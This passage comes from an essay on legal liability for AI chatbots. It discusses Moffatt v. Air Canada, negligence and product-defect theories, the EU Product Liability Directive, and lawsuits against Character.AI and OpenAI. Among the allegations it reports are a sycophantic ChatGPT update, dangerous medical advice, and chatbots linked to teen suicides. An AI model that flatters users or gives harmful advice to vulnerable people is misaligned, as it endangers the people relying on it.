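- **Damage.** Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

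The tribunal found Air Canada negligent without discussing how the airline built or tested its chatbot, and Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal reasoned mainly that the airline had not explained why customers should trust the web page over the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. A record of careful tests might have helped Air Canada, but this case doesn't show how much.

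It is clearer that failing to produce evidence hurt Air Canada. The airline did not show what the bereavement fare had been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 each way. The tribunal drew an adverse inference, meaning it assumed that any evidence the airline was holding back would not have helped its case.

Lawyers disagree about how important the Moffatt decision is. Barry Sookman (2024) calls it a milestone, though an incremental one, since the law had already dealt with the liability of people who use pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Hedley seems right that it carries little authority, since other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. But the result would be unwelcome to a company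 that relies on telling customers to double-check its chatbot's answers. The decision mentions no warning beside the chatbot, though, and a prominent one might have made Moffatt's reliance less reasonable.

### Negligence and product defect

If the benazepril answer injured a baby, the family could sue for negligence, for a defective product or both. The main difference is that negligence concerns what the company did, while product liability concerns the product.

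To succeed in negligence, the family has to show that the chain owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. Foreseeability helps decide whether the chain owed anyone a duty and which precautions were reasonable, and it usually limits liability to the kinds of harm the chain could have expected. It is enough that the chain could have foreseen a child being injured by a chatbot's wrong answer about medicines in pregnancy, even if it could not have foreseen this customer or this medicine.

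The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could expect to prevent:

**B < P × L**

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose that reading a hundred stored passages costs the chain $500 in staff time, and that skipping this creates a 1% chance of an injury that causes a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $20,000, which is more than $500, so skipping the check is negligent. These figures are invented, and courts rarely do this calculation. If nobody could have foreseen the fault, a court would put P close to zero.

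In many American states, a product can be defective in three ways:

- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design. The missing headings could be one, if the design called for headings. The maker is liable however careful it was, and foreseeability hardly matters.
- A **design defect** exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The family of the customer with the empty inhaler could argue that the chatbot should have asked how much medicine was left.
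- A **warning defect** exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

Lawyers developed these categories for physical goods, and a defendant can object that a chatbot isn't a product at all.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon settle much of that argument. It expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts take its reasonably foreseeable use into account.

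It is hard for a claimant to prove that a company's chatbot was defective, so the directive makes this easier. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include a hazard log. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed, which weakens this second presumption because fewer mandatory requirements apply until those duties start.

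A company can defend itself by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is objective, so failing to look for the defect wouldn't help the pharmacy chain.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help someone in Moffatt's position.

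It is less certain that the directive covers a wrong answer. In 2021, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper's health tip that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault was in the advice, not the paper. Under the new directive, information is likewise not a product. The pharmacy chain could argue that its chatbot only gave information. The family could reply that the defect was in the software, which retrieved the wrong passage. The family's argument seems stronger in the case of the missing headings, but it is weaker when every part worked and the advice was simply poor.

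### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

American courts have come close to answering such questions about Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. According to Wisner Baum, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, the suit also named Google and alleged defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

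In May 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the negligence and product liability claims, according to Wondrasek's *Character.AI Lawsuits 2026*. The judge let the product claims proceed only where they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling means only that the claims could succeed if the family's allegations are true.

No jury decided whether they were. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits. Fortune (2026) reported that they disclosed no details and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The judge then dismissed Garcia's case, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. The families may have received compensation, but the public did not learn which failures Character.AI had foreseen. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) filed a separate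 complaint against Character.AI, also in January.

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blames high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company says it will close the service if no buyer wants to continue it. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits and makes people with unsettled claims share a company's remaining assets with other creditors.

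The suits against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. The following are allegations, and several of them describe failures like those on the pharmacy's worksheet:

- A mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, as CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports.
- A Florida pastor alleges that dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him delay care until he had a massive blood clot in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes the complaint).
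- Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.
- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse it of effectively practising medicine without a licence.

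If these cases reach trial, the plaintiffs will want to know what OpenAI's staff discussed and tested before each release. They would look for documents like the company's published account of the sycophantic update.

### Is it safer not to look?

A cautious lawyer could conclude from all this that the pharmacy chain should never have made a worksheet. The reasoning would go as follows:

1. Writing down a risk proves that the company knew about it.
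2. A company that knew about a risk and released the chatbot anyway is more likely to lose in court.
3. A company that never looked cannot be shown to have known.
4. A company that didn't know is not liable.

The first premise is largely true. Plaintiffs in American cases can demand internal documents, and the new EU directive gives European courts a similar power. A company can try to keep its assessment confidential by having its lawyers commission it, since communications made to get legal advice are often protected. But this protection usually covers the advice and not the underlying facts, and a log that only lawyers can read doesn't help the developer who has to fix the search very much.

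The second premise is only partly true. If the chain listed the wrong-medicine failure on its worksheet and did nothing, a jury in many American states could add punitive damages for consciously ignoring a known danger. If the chain repaired the search, tested it and recorded the result, the same worksheet would be evidence of reasonable care. Negligence law doesn't require zero risk, but under product liability law even a careful company can be liable for a defect.

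People leave more traces than the third premise implies. A pharmacist might have complained by email, or the AI company might have sent a warning. Other chatbots' failures are in the news.

The fourth premise is false. Negligence covers what a company should have known as well as what it did know, and a maker is liable for a manufacturing defect regardless of what it knew. The EU directive's defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. The chain could hardly persuade a judge that a fault visible in the first ten passages was undiscoverable.

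The argument also quietly assumes that looking doesn't change how many people get hurt. Suppose that without a check, six families suffer an injury over several years and half of them win in court. With a check, the chain finds the fault and only one family suffers an injury, but the worksheet guarantees that this family wins. The chain loses three cases without the check and one with it. (Again, the figures are invented.)

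The lawyer still has a point if the chain is unlikely to be sued. The customer who asked about benazepril may never connect the injury with the chatbot, and then the company loses nothing by not having looked for the failure. Looking is also risky if the company can't afford to fix what it finds. It should then narrow the chatbot's task, but a manager with a launch date to meet may prefer not to know about the problems.

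Lawmakers can give providers more reason to look for failures. Utah's defence does this directly, although it covers only one type of chatbot and some claims. Disclosure duties also help, because a provider that has to pass on its list of risks can't treat it as a private liability. Under the AI Act's *Recital 65*, the instructions for a high-risk system should include known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks, including through foreseeable misuse. The word "foreseeable" matters because a supplier that avoids testing has less to disclose if a duty covers only *known* problems. The duty to tell a new provider about failure modes is limited in this way.

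A legislature could also encourage frank risk assessments before release by limiting their use as evidence. There is a precedent in American federal courts, where an injured person generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. But similar protection for risk assessments would deprive injured families of some of their best evidence. Protecting only companies that acted on what they found, as Utah does, seems better.

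### Strict liability or a duty of care

A law can also remove the advantage of ignorance by making companies liable regardless of what they knew. In New Jersey, Assembly Bill A5607 would expressly open chatbots to product liability claims and add rules on content and data privacy. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, which reproduces part of an article from The National Law Review, reports that legislators introduced the bill on 5 October 2026 and that a committee approved it two weeks later and sent it to another committee. EPIC, a privacy group, helped write the model bill that supporters say A5607 is based on. The article's headline describes the effect as strict liability, which means a provider is liable for harm from its product even if it was careful.

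Supporters of strict liability can argue that a company that must pay whether or not it was at fault has a strong reason to search for failures, and that its hazard log can no longer hurt it by proving fault. But strict liability does little to deter a company that can't pay, as Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests. It could also be hard on small deployers, depending on who counts as the provider. If the pharmacy chain had to pay for a flaw in the AI company's model, it would need a contract that let it recover the money.

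Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wants Congress to give chatbot companies a duty of care towards children. In the group's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Allie Maloney points out that no federal law specifically requires these companies to test for harm to children. The proposed law would require them to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, evaluate their products and publish the results. British MPs have also called for safety tests before release.

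Maloney argues that voluntary promises are too easy to withdraw, and that companies profit from keeping young users engaged. The strongest part of the proposal is publication, since outsiders could then compare what companies tested with what went wrong. Its weak point is the meaning of "reasonable", because a company could test for the wrong thing in good faith, as OpenAI did before the sycophantic update. Maloney says such a law could likely have led OpenAI to catch a recent fault, in which ChatGPT didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. That depends on whether the required tests would have included long and indirect conversations about suicide.

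Legislators could also combine the two approaches. A duty of care would require companies to take precautions before anyone is hurt, and strict liability would make them compensate the people those precautions failed to protect.

### Free speech and innovation

In the Garcia case, Character.AI argued, among other defences, that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers its chatbots' output. The argument deserves to be taken seriously because chatbots usually harm people through words, and people have a right to receive information as well as to express it. If companies have to pay damages whenever words contribute to a harm, they may block lawful conversations about suicide, drugs or pregnancy, including some that would have helped people.

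Older cases give the argument some support. In 1991, an American appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopaedia was not liable to two people who had relied on it, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that the ideas in a book are not a product and that publishers have no general duty to check them. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass.

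A pharmacy chatbot is more like the chart than the encyclopaedia, because customers ask it for specific answers to act on and the chain has presented it as a source of such answers. A chatbot that discusses philosophy is closer to the encyclopaedia. In the Garcia case, the judge declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled, so no higher court reviewed the question.

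Legislators can reduce the conflict with freedom of expression by regulating a chatbot's design instead of the opinions it expresses. A rule that a chatbot must hand a customer in danger over to a person doesn't forbid any idea. California's rule on suicide content comes closer to restricting speech, because it concerns what the chatbot may produce. When the EU banned AI-made intimate images, it acknowledged that the ban interferes with freedom of expression but justified it as narrow, because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people and requires only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A rule against misleading anyone about health would be much harder to justify as narrow.

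The innovation objection is mainly about cost. A large company can employ people to run a risk management system, but a small one may give up on a useful chatbot or buy a finished product from the large company. The EU partly accepted this in 2026, when it said that compliance was more burdensome than expected. It postponed the high-risk duties and simplified the paperwork for more small and medium-sized companies. It also said that it was not reducing protection, which is hard to reconcile with a 16-month delay for the listed uses.

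The effort depends heavily on what the law requires. A complete Article 9 system could be too much for a chatbot that gives opening hours. The pharmacy chain would need only an afternoon to have someone read a sample of the stored passages before a chatbot answers questions about medicines.
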